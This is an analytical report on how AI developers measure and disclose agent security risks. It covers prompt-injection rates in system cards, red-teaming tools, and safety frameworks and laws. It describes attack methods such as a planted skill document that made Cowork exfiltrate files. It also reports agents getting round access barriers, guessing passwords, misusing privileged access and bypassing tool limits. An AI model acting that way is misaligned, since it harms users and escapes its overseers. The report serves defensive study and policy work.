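| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | Anthropic | Whatever the public service includes | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | OpenAI | Not stated | 27.0% |
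| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | OpenAI | On | 8.5% |

The most likely reason is the choice of attacks. Anthropic's set comes from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's larger set also includes attacks from April. The model's settings may have differed too. Astra's 8.5 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent therefore don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable.

Both companies report results for Sol, which allows a rough correction. If the April attacks raised every model's rate by the same proportion, Astra's rate on Anthropic's set would be about 6 percent. That would still be three times the rate for Opus 5, which had no extra safeguards. But new attacks may not affect all models equally, so this is only a reason to expect that Anthropic is ahead on this benchmark. Testing Astra and Opus 5 on the same attacks would settle the question.

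Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same 8.5 percent rate as Astra, but Gemini's rate, from Gray Swan's earlier public competition, was per single attempt, so it is a far worse result.

### Why a hundred tries are not a hundred equal chances

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives one of the few published sets of success rates for repeated attacks. Strong attacks from Gray Swan's ART benchmark succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single try, 33.6 percent within ten tries and 63 percent within a hundred. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has two such charts, one for indirect injection alone and one that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. The figures probably come from the combined chart, because Anthropic's later results for indirect attacks alone are much lower. If so, they are too high for attacks through a hostile email or web page, but repeated tries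 would raise the success rate in either chart.

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7 percent, the chance of at least one success should be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The reported figures are lower, and much lower at a hundred attempts.

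Differences in how vulnerable the scenarios are can explain the gap. If attacks never succeed in 37 percent of scenarios, and each attempt on the others has a 7.5 percent chance of success, the average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7 percent, but extra attempts achieve nothing in that 37 percent.

| Attempts | Equal scenarios | Reported for Opus 4.5 | 37% of scenarios unbreakable |
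|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The match is close, but it doesn't prove that any scenario is unbreakable. Many other mixtures would fit three numbers about as well, and the attempts may be so similar that one failure makes the next more likely.

The average risk, 63 percent in this example, therefore applies to hardly any company. An attacker with a hundred tries would almost certainly succeed against a company whose use resembles a breakable scenario, while a company in the other group would be safe from these particular attacks.

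The browser results for Opus 5 are even more uneven. Without safeguards and with thinking on, 3.70 percent of 1,290 attempts succeeded. All of these successes, about 48, came from 11 of the 129 scenarios, where attacks worked more than 40 percent of the time. Anthropic doesn't describe what those 11 scenarios have in common. A customer could use that information to keep the agent away from similar tasks.

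### Thousands of attacks and a handful of tricks

A large set of attacks may also be less varied than its size suggests. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports on a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 practice tasks. They then retrained separate copies of the model on each attacker's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

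| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Test tasks broken after retraining, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith found far more attacks, but the model that trained on them was easier to hijack. The researchers think this is partly because an attack tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, keeps rewording it. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured variety in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model that trains on thousands of such variants learns to resist only a few tricks.

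The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded in less than 0.5 percent of attempts on average in a public set of everyday tasks. Attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 test tasks.

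PIPETTE's retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of normal tasks, slightly more than before retraining. Under one type of attack, it still finished the user's task 58.10 percent of the time, compared with 16.19 percent for an agent behind PromptGuard, a filter that discards any suspicious document, including the data the agent needs. Attack success rates alone don't reflect this difference, because an agent that stops working at the first sign of an attack also scores well.

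The study was small, with 40 test tasks and models of at most 27 billion parameters. The tasks were known weak spots, and a difference of eight tasks could partly be chance. The researchers don't claim that repetition is the only cause, and they haven't compared their automatic sorting of techniques with human judgement. But PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested, so the number of attacks is at best an incomplete measure of how thorough a test was.

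Readers therefore can't tell from the totals of 1,130 and 1,810 attacks how many different techniques Opus 5 or Astra withstood. Gray Swan's attacks at least come from many people, and Anthropic describes removing duplicates. But the set favours attacks that worked on several models, so it might consist mostly of a few general tricks. Reporting the number of techniques alongside the number of attacks would show how varied the attacks were.

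### OpenAI's own injection test

OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company built. Astra resisted indirect attacks in 99.79 percent of queries, up from 96.23 percent, apparently for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore fell from about one query in 27 to about one in 480. On direct attacks, Astra scored 99.99 percent.

OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, and a model should do well against the kind of attacker used in its training. OpenAI says that half the prompts in its jailbreak tests came from an attacker it had kept out of training. It does not mention such a split for the injection test or say how many scenarios the test included. The split matters because, as the PIPETTE results show, a model can learn to resist little beyond the attacks its training attacker used most.

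The Gray Swan result suggests that outside attacks are harder for Astra to resist. If each attempt had a 0.21 percent chance of success, 15 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 3 percent chance, compared with the 8.5 percent that OpenAI reports from Gray Swan's set. To its credit, OpenAI publishes the outside result in the same section. Its shorter public summary, *Safety overview* (2026), only calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" and gives neither figure.

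The card's alignment section describes another relevant test, in which OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task on a computer that held a simulated message board. Messages there encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52 percent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI classifies this as communication between agents, but for the user it is very close to indirect prompt injection. OpenAI revised the scenario repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so 52 percent isn't a typical rate. Still, someone who read only the injection section would think Sol resisted about 96 percent of such text.

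### Harmful actions without an attacker

OpenAI also measured mistakes like the email to the wrong Mike. Its tests had the agent use workplace programs for email, messaging, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tests difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and ask. Users get the policy by default.

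| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security settings | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
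| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Getting round a restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some single outcomes have higher rates than the total, so OpenAI must have calculated each over a different group of tasks. OpenAI also selected difficult cases, so the rates aren't estimates for ordinary office work, and the comparison between models is more useful. The policy removed more than half of Sol's failures but few of Astra's, which suggests that Astra had already learned most of what the policy requires. The policy had no clear effect on Astra's data leaks, and an instruction to ask first doesn't help when the agent doesn't recognize that a file is confidential.

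Astra destroyed nothing in these tests, which is encouraging after the PocketOS deletion. But the agent in that incident went wrong when it ran into an obstacle, and Astra is less reliable when it meets one. In a separate test of office tasks with barriers such as an "access denied" error, Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19 percent of runs and Sol in 64 percent. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low and that it had switched off outside safeguards.

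OpenAI also replayed internal coding work with Astra in place of the earlier model. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave an automated job broader permissions than the task needed. Excess permissions like these made the PocketOS accident possible, but in OpenAI's test the agent created them itself.

### Google's figures

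Google is harder to compare with the other two. In March 2026, VentureBeat reported that the model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack rates. If a card reports only an improvement over the previous model, customers can't tell whether the rate fell from 40 percent to 20 percent or from 2 percent to 1 percent. VentureBeat was describing an older model, so its report doesn't show what Google discloses about Gemini 4 Argon.

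A competitor's system card is a poor substitute for a developer's own reporting. Anthropic includes Gemini 3.1 Pro in its chart of Gray Swan results but warns that the comparison is unfair, because participants in the competition had attacked that model to produce the test set. Attacks tend to work best on the models they were written for.

Google DeepMind's own study of Gemini 4 Argon does give an unflattering absolute rate. But the study is a research paper about an attack method, and a company choosing an office assistant is less likely to find it than a model card.

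### Later cards and additions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, but that result concerns users who ask for harmful help, not strangers who hijack an agent.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to thezvi's outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the new system card has a section on how likely the model is to publish harmful content to public package registries. Coding agents install software from such registries, so an agent that published a harmful package could endanger people who had never used that agent.

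Reporting has improved in a year. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's browser tests covered only its own extension, and another model judged whether an attack had succeeded. A program now checks the outcome, and Anthropic keeps the test environments out of training. OpenAI has dropped two injection tests that were too easy for recent models. It also amended Astra's card after release, adding limitations to the section on alignment and an appendix about dots, its new always-on agents. A developer can therefore keep a system card up to date after launch. Anthropic has promised to update the Opus 5 card once it has results from a new bug bounty.

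### What the injection sections leave out

Anthropic's system cards define prompt injection as a malicious instruction "hidden in tool results". This covers a hostile email or web page, but not instruction files such as AGENTS.md or hidden text in a tool's description. OpenAI's outside test likewise covers instructions in untrusted content. Neither company reports a rate for agent data injection, where the attacker forges data instead of giving instructions.

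The prompt injection sections also contain little about what an agent can access. The test scenarios fix the agent's tools in advance, so customers can't learn from the results which permissions a connected mailbox grants by default or which approval mode a new user starts in. OpenAI's workplace table is a partial exception because it marks the default setting.

Some companies buy access to a model through a programming interface and write their agent's harness themselves. Anthropic describes probes and auto mode as safeguards in its own products, but doesn't say in the injection sections whether these companies get them too. If they don't, and don't add equivalent protection, the figures without safeguards are the relevant ones. For a web-browsing agent built on Opus 4.8, that would mean 31.5 percent of attempts succeed instead of 0.5 percent. Similarly, if a company builds on GPT-5.6 Sol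 without writing a confirmation policy, the figures without such a policy are more relevant.

Flaws in particular products are missing too. VentureBeat describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Cowork. The user connected a folder of confidential files in which an attacker had planted a document disguised as a skill. Cowork's sandbox blocked most outside addresses but allowed Anthropic's own interface, so instructions hidden in the document made Cowork send the files there. The attack worked with Opus 4.5, which, with thinking on, had resisted every attempt in Anthropic's computer-use test. The injection sections for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 don't mention this attack or the flaws in Anthropic's browser extension and GitHub action.

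The cards do include some past incidents, mainly cases where the model itself misbehaved. OpenAI built several of Astra's tests after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic reports that an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service.

Anthropic has also begun to publish such incidents separately. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around access tokens or fees. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-reading tool. Anthropic does not name the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and says the impact was minimal.

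## What company safety frameworks and laws require developers to report

Developers' injection tests leave out default permissions and the flaws found in particular products. One explanation is that developers report on the risks covered by their own safety frameworks and by laws in the EU, California and New York. If that is right, those frameworks and laws should also leave out the risk of an office agent leaking a file.

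### Three company frameworks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most set thresholds for capabilities that would pose severe risk. The three leading developers' frameworks also work this way:

| Framework | Risks with thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
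| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

The thresholds are high. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Models cross the research threshold if, for example, they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

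OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A leaked payroll file doesn't qualify because it isn't severe on OpenAI's scale, even though such a leak is plausible and irreversible, and developers already measure how often prompt injections succeed.

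Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also addresses "severe risks". When Google revised its thresholds in 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the changes were meant to separate "routine operational concerns" from the most consequential threats. Google therefore appears to have excluded everyday failures deliberately.

These documents change often. Anthropic has published five versions of its policy in 2026. Its page about the policy describes the changes in versions 3.1 to 3.3, and none of them concerns the security of customers' agents (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

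### Attacking others and being attacked

The cyber category in both OpenAI's and Google's frameworks measures what a model can do to other people's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. That rating doesn't measure how easily a hostile email can take control of Astra.

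The security measures in the frameworks mostly protect the developer. Anthropic's recommendations include controls on outside software to prevent theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI has a programme to protect its weights, training data and customer data from unauthorised access, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection already has authorised access to its user's files.

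Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is a partial exception. It covers systems with extensive access to sensitive assets that could carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". That direction could come from an attacker who hijacks an agent. However, the sabotage has to make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly to AI used inside AI companies for now. An injection in an accountant's mailbox would not count, though the same injection might if it reached an agent training Anthropic's next model.

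Anthropic applies these categories in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 60 pages long. According to one of its headings, catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use than from Anthropic's own.

### What the laws count as catastrophic

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the law requires large developers to publish details of their efforts to prevent public safety risks. Large developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Companies such as HubSpot that build agents on other firms' models generally have no duties under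 the law.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime (including theft) without meaningful human oversight.

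The law excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Several of the agent flaws described earlier, such as the forged click in Claude for Chrome, were in the software around the model, so a developer could argue that the law does not cover harm from such flaws, however severe.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

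- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

SB 53 sets a reporting deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The law also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks.

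New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, but the act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours.

The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public safety or fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

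The act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, and "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Under the code, developers have between two and 15 days to send a first report to the EU's AI Office, depending on the harm.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public document for both SB 53 and the EU code. It lists the code's four risks, uses California's $1 billion figure and mentions more than 50 fatalities. This overlap is good evidence that the law determines what such documents cover.

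### One leaked payroll file

Suppose a firm with 200 employees uses an office agent that can read its mail and files. An attacker hijacks the agent with an email, and the agent sends the payroll file to a stranger. The file contains names, salaries, bank details and national identification numbers. At least two companies besides the employer may be involved, one that makes the agent and one that developed its model.

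The three company frameworks require no report. Neither do SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since nobody has died and the loss would have to exceed $5 million per employee to reach $1 billion. The other rules give a more varied picture:

| Rule | Does the leak trigger it? | Who reports | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Doubtful | The model's developer | The AI Office, within 15 days |
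| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes | The employer | The data protection authority, within 72 hours; employees, without undue delay |
| California's breach law | Yes | The employer | Employees, within 30 days |
| New York's breach law | Yes | The employer | Employees, within 30 days; also the attorney general |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Possibly | The agent's maker | A national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours; also affected users |

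Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a lawyer could argue that the leak is a serious incident under the AI Act. But a successful attack doesn't prove that anyone broke data protection law, and the model's developer might never hear about a leak at one customer.

Data protection law contains the clearest reporting requirement. Under the GDPR, the employer must notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must also tell the employees if the risk to them is high. The risk would be high if a stranger had their bank details and identification numbers. If the agent's maker processes the file on the employer's behalf, it must alert the employer without undue delay once it learns of the breach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority from 72 to 96 hours and requiring that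 notification only for high-risk breaches, which would probably still include a payroll leak.

California requires notice to its attorney general only when a breach affects more than 500 residents, so an employer whose breach affected its 200 staff would have to tell only the staff. New York sets no minimum for notifying its attorney general.

These reports protect the employees but do little for the agent's other customers. The GDPR doesn't expressly require the employer to name the agent or its model, and authorities don't normally publish individual notifications. A hundred firms could report leaks through the same agent without anyone connecting them. The deadlines also start only when the employer becomes aware of the breach, and the employer may take a long time to notice an attack like EchoLeak, which leaves few traces on the customer's side.

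The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring what those other customers need. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users.

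Whether the act applies depends on how the company supplies its agent. A browser extension or a coding program on a user's computer is a product under the act. A service that runs entirely on the vendor's website usually isn't, although the act does cover remote processing that an installed product needs to function. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which could include susceptibility to injection. But no regulator or court appears to have settled whether a model's general tendency to follow hostile text counts as a vulnerability, or whether the term covers only specific flaws in the product.

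The duty to report also depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, which researchers' demonstrations don't provide. Microsoft repaired the three ReLeak flaws in Copilot after the duty began, but Cato Networks knew of no affected customers. Without evidence of an attack, Microsoft would have had no duty to report them as exploited, even if Copilot is covered. The same condition would exclude most of the flaws researchers found in Claude for Chrome and the GitHub agents.

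### Should rules start at catastrophe?

Google DeepMind (2025) defends its thresholds by arguing that a framework should address risks "in proportion to their severity". Society can recover from a leaked payroll file, a kind of incident that courts, insurers and data protection authorities have handled for decades, but an engineered pandemic would give nobody a chance to learn from the first case. Staff who had to assess every customer's misconfigured mailbox would also have less time for the rare event that justifies the framework. Anthropic similarly says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

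This approach can miss small harms that add up. If an average leak costs a firm $100,000, 10,000 leaks cost $1 billion. SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, so the total would trigger a report only if the state treated all the leaks as one event. That might be possible if one worm caused them, but not if unrelated criminals used the same weakness over two years.

Another problem with capability thresholds is that an agent can become more dangerous without any change in its model. If a vendor connects the same model to a million more mailboxes, the model crosses no capability threshold, but an attacker could steal from many more people.

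The argument for thresholds is a convincing reason to have separate frameworks for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't justify leaving everyday harms without any public report. A developer could keep its catastrophic-risk framework unchanged and regularly publish a separate count of successful attacks on its agents, including those below every threshold. OpenAI may already have some of this information, because its internal plan for responding to AI safety incidents covers more than the incidents it must report by law.

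### How much the rules explain

The rules explain the contents of some documents well. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but SB 53 names them as a risk, so Anthropic covers them in the separate compliance framework it published for that law. Anthropic states in its policy that it will address legal requirements beyond the policy's scope in separate documents.

The explanation is weaker for the pattern in the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers only what developers had published before SB 53 took effect. Some companies had prepared early, but the American laws can't have caused years of emphasis on catastrophic risk. Anthropic, for example, adopted its first policy in September 2023.

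Companies also influenced the laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In a June 2026 proposal for further legislation, Anthropic (2026) again based developers' obligations on four catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. A company that helped choose the categories can't fully excuse an omission by pointing to the law.

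Developers can publish more than the law requires. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI publish attack rates for prompt injection, although none of these rules specifically requires them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post by OpenAI, also describes how the company isolates and monitors its models, and the company concludes there that it should train frontier models without live internet access. That rule would have made it harder for an agent to reach the Australian Medicare portal.

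When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it also moved the risk of persuasion out of the framework and into other policies and its investigations of misuse. It could handle agent security the same way, but readers would then need to know which document covers it and whether that document contains results or only rules.

Critics worry that compliance documents may replace stronger promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework is a weaker alternative to its policy, with no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Outside checks on the voluntary frameworks are also limited. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's framework, welcomes several changes but finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little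 external accountability.

The rules therefore explain what developers put in their frameworks and risk reports, but much less of what they leave out of system cards. Anthropic and OpenAI already use the cards to discuss risks far below any catastrophic threshold. These laws don't prevent them from adding an agent's default permissions or a list of the flaws fixed that year.

### Official standards for agents

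Governments have begun to work directly on agent security. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. Its questions covered indirect prompt injection, poisoned models, and agents that cause harm without an attacker. In February, NIST launched an initiative to develop standards for agents.

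This work does not require developers to report anything. CAISI is not a regulator, and NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires companies to follow them. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice, published in August, is also non-binding.

A standard could still affect disclosure indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and OpenAI's framework cites NIST's guidance on AI risk. If NIST published a standard for testing agents against injection, a developer might have to explain how it uses that standard. But the requirement applies to frameworks for catastrophic risk, so the developer could reasonably leave the office agent out of its explanation. A customer who wants test results could get them sooner by writing the standard into a purchase contract.

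## Other explanations for the omissions, and where vulnerabilities are reported instead

Laws and company frameworks explain little of what system cards leave out about agents. Other explanations are that the flaw is outside the model, that the card predates the flaw, that there is no agreed way to measure the risk, that details would help attackers, that disclosure would hurt sales, and that developers report the flaw elsewhere. Companies seldom state their motives, so much of the evidence is indirect.

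### Is the gap specific to security?

Explanations that apply only to security, such as fear of helping attackers, become less convincing if developers leave out other information just as often. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) provide a rough check in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They took 100 model cards (documents that each describe one model) from Hugging Face, where developers share models, and marked 11 categories of information in each card as detailed, merely mentioned or absent.

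More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation and about 60 percent covered bias, often superficially. Roughly 60 percent named uses the model wasn't meant for, and only about 20 percent discussed interpretability, or how people can understand a model's workings. Developers therefore document a model's risks less thoroughly than what people need to run it. Fear of attackers can't explain why a card omits bias or unsuitable uses.

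The check is imperfect because none of the 11 categories is dedicated to security, and many Hugging Face models come from small teams. Mamirov and colleagues also write that several critical categories fell below 50 percent, but they report a figure that low only for interpretability.

They also built an automated scoring system and tried it on 50 models. For each topic, software searches the web for documentation and three language models vote on how complete it is. The frontier companies xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60. The 50 models together lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200), hallucinations (124 of 200) and child safety (116 of 200). The votes don't measure whether what developers wrote is true.

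### The flaw is outside the model

A card that describes a model will miss flaws in the harness or in a customer's settings. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, observes that most system cards focus narrowly on the model and omit components such as data connectors, caches and access controls. It argues that the risk of an assistant that retrieves company documents often depends more on its connectors' permissions than on the model. In a report to the CVE Board (2025), which manages the rules of the CVE catalogue, a working group on AI similarly found that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. EchoLeak and the forged click in Claude for Chrome are both examples.

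The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among five groups: model developers, the deployers who offer an agent to users, suppliers of tools and harnesses, outside parties such as merchants whose sites agents visit, and users. Developers should defend the model against injection and help the others add safeguards. Deployers should isolate the agent and limit its access, and users decide how much to trust it with. The Forum represents developers, who benefit if others share the responsibility, but some division is unavoidable when customers configure their own agents, as HubSpot's customers do.

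This explains an omission only when different companies control the model and the rest of the agent. Anthropic makes both Claude and its browser extension, and OpenAI makes both GPT and Codex, so either company could describe the harness in a card. Anthropic already does so in part by reporting attack rates with its products' safeguards switched on.

Default settings are also the vendor's responsibility. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the organisations that assign CVE numbers, recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. They recommend against doing so when the insecurity results from an authorised user changing a well-documented setting. On that basis, the vendor is responsible for explaining the permissions that a mailbox connector requests at installation, while the customer is responsible for any decision to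 turn off approval prompts.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file for each deployed agent that lists which actions it may take, must not take and must refer to a person. For the inbox assistant, the file might allow reading mail, forbid deleting it and require approval before writing to a new recipient. Mavračić notes that existing cards describe how developers built and tested a system but don't set rules for its operation. If vendors published these files, buyers could compare agents' default permissions. The rules would protect users reliably only if ordinary software enforced them, because a hijacked model might ignore a file it merely reads.

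### The card came out before the flaw

Developers usually write a card for a release, but products and attacks change from week to week. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that few cards record failures and repairs over time. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely revise a model's documentation after major updates to the model.

But developers can change a card after publishing it, as OpenAI did with its Astra card. Timing also can't explain why a card omits a flaw that the developer already knew about. Anthropic had known for months about the flaws in its GitHub action and browser extension when it published the Opus 5 card, whose section on prompt injection mentions neither. The more likely reason is that Anthropic considers such flaws outside the scope of a model's card, though it hasn't said so.

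Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card" to keep cards current. It would list known hazards, the safeguard against each, and the flaws fixed in each version. Security flaws would keep their CVE numbers, and safety hazards would get a new identifier, the AI Safety Hazard (ASH) number. In the paper's invented example, a health chatbot gives dangerous medical advice when users ask about celebrity wellness trends. The company assigns the problem an ASH number, strengthens a filter and publishes a new version of the card with a dated list of changes.

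Updating such a card takes work, so the paper suggests generating it automatically whenever a company builds a new version of the system. Software could then block a release if the card lacked a security contact or listed a hazard but not what had been done about it. Automation works well for version numbers and settings, but a person still has to decide whether a run of complaints amounts to a hazard and describe it honestly. Companies would assign their own ASH numbers until a central body exists, which the paper acknowledges could cause duplicates and confusion.

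### Nobody agrees on a measure

Many agent-security problems have no standard benchmark or testing method, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The published figures support this, since Anthropic and OpenAI reported different failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol on two versions of one benchmark. A developer could reasonably worry that readers will compare its figure with a rival's even when the tests differ.

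But both companies publish attack rates anyway, and the lack of a measure is no reason to omit facts that don't need one, such as which approval mode new users start in or which flaws the developer fixed last year.

Developers also have no agreed format for their safety documents. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section titles in the documents they studied, including 97 for information about how to use a model. They propose that all developers report a core set of 20 to 30 fields in a form that software can read and compare.

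A shared format could also make omissions permanent if its designers leave out necessary fields. The scoring table in *AI Transparency Atlas* has 36 subsections (23 according to the text), but none specifically covers prompt injection, tool permissions or approval settings. Of the 100 points, four are for jailbreaks, two for adversarial robustness and one for red-teaming results. A developer could score highly without publishing anything about how its agent handles a hostile email.

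### Details would help attackers

Security researchers have long dealt with this problem through coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the supplier gets time to repair it, and both then publish. The CVE Program doesn't require a particular disclosure policy, but it lists secrecy during the repair and an agreed publication date as common elements. Aim Labs and Microsoft handled EchoLeak this way.

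Anthropic withheld the names of organisations affected by Claude's unintended actions, citing the risk of exposing weaknesses, but it still described the incidents.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend "open design and closed exploit details". Developers would publish a system's design, test methods and general hazards, but share working attack prompts and filter thresholds only through trusted channels. The researchers argue that publishing source code led people to find more flaws and fix them faster, although early critics of open-source software feared it would help attackers.

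The comparison with open-source software works less well for prompt injection, because suppliers can fix a faulty program, but nobody has fully fixed models' tendency to follow hostile text. Attacks can also outlast the model they were written for, as the browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 did, so developers have good reason to keep the text of successful attacks secret, possibly for years.

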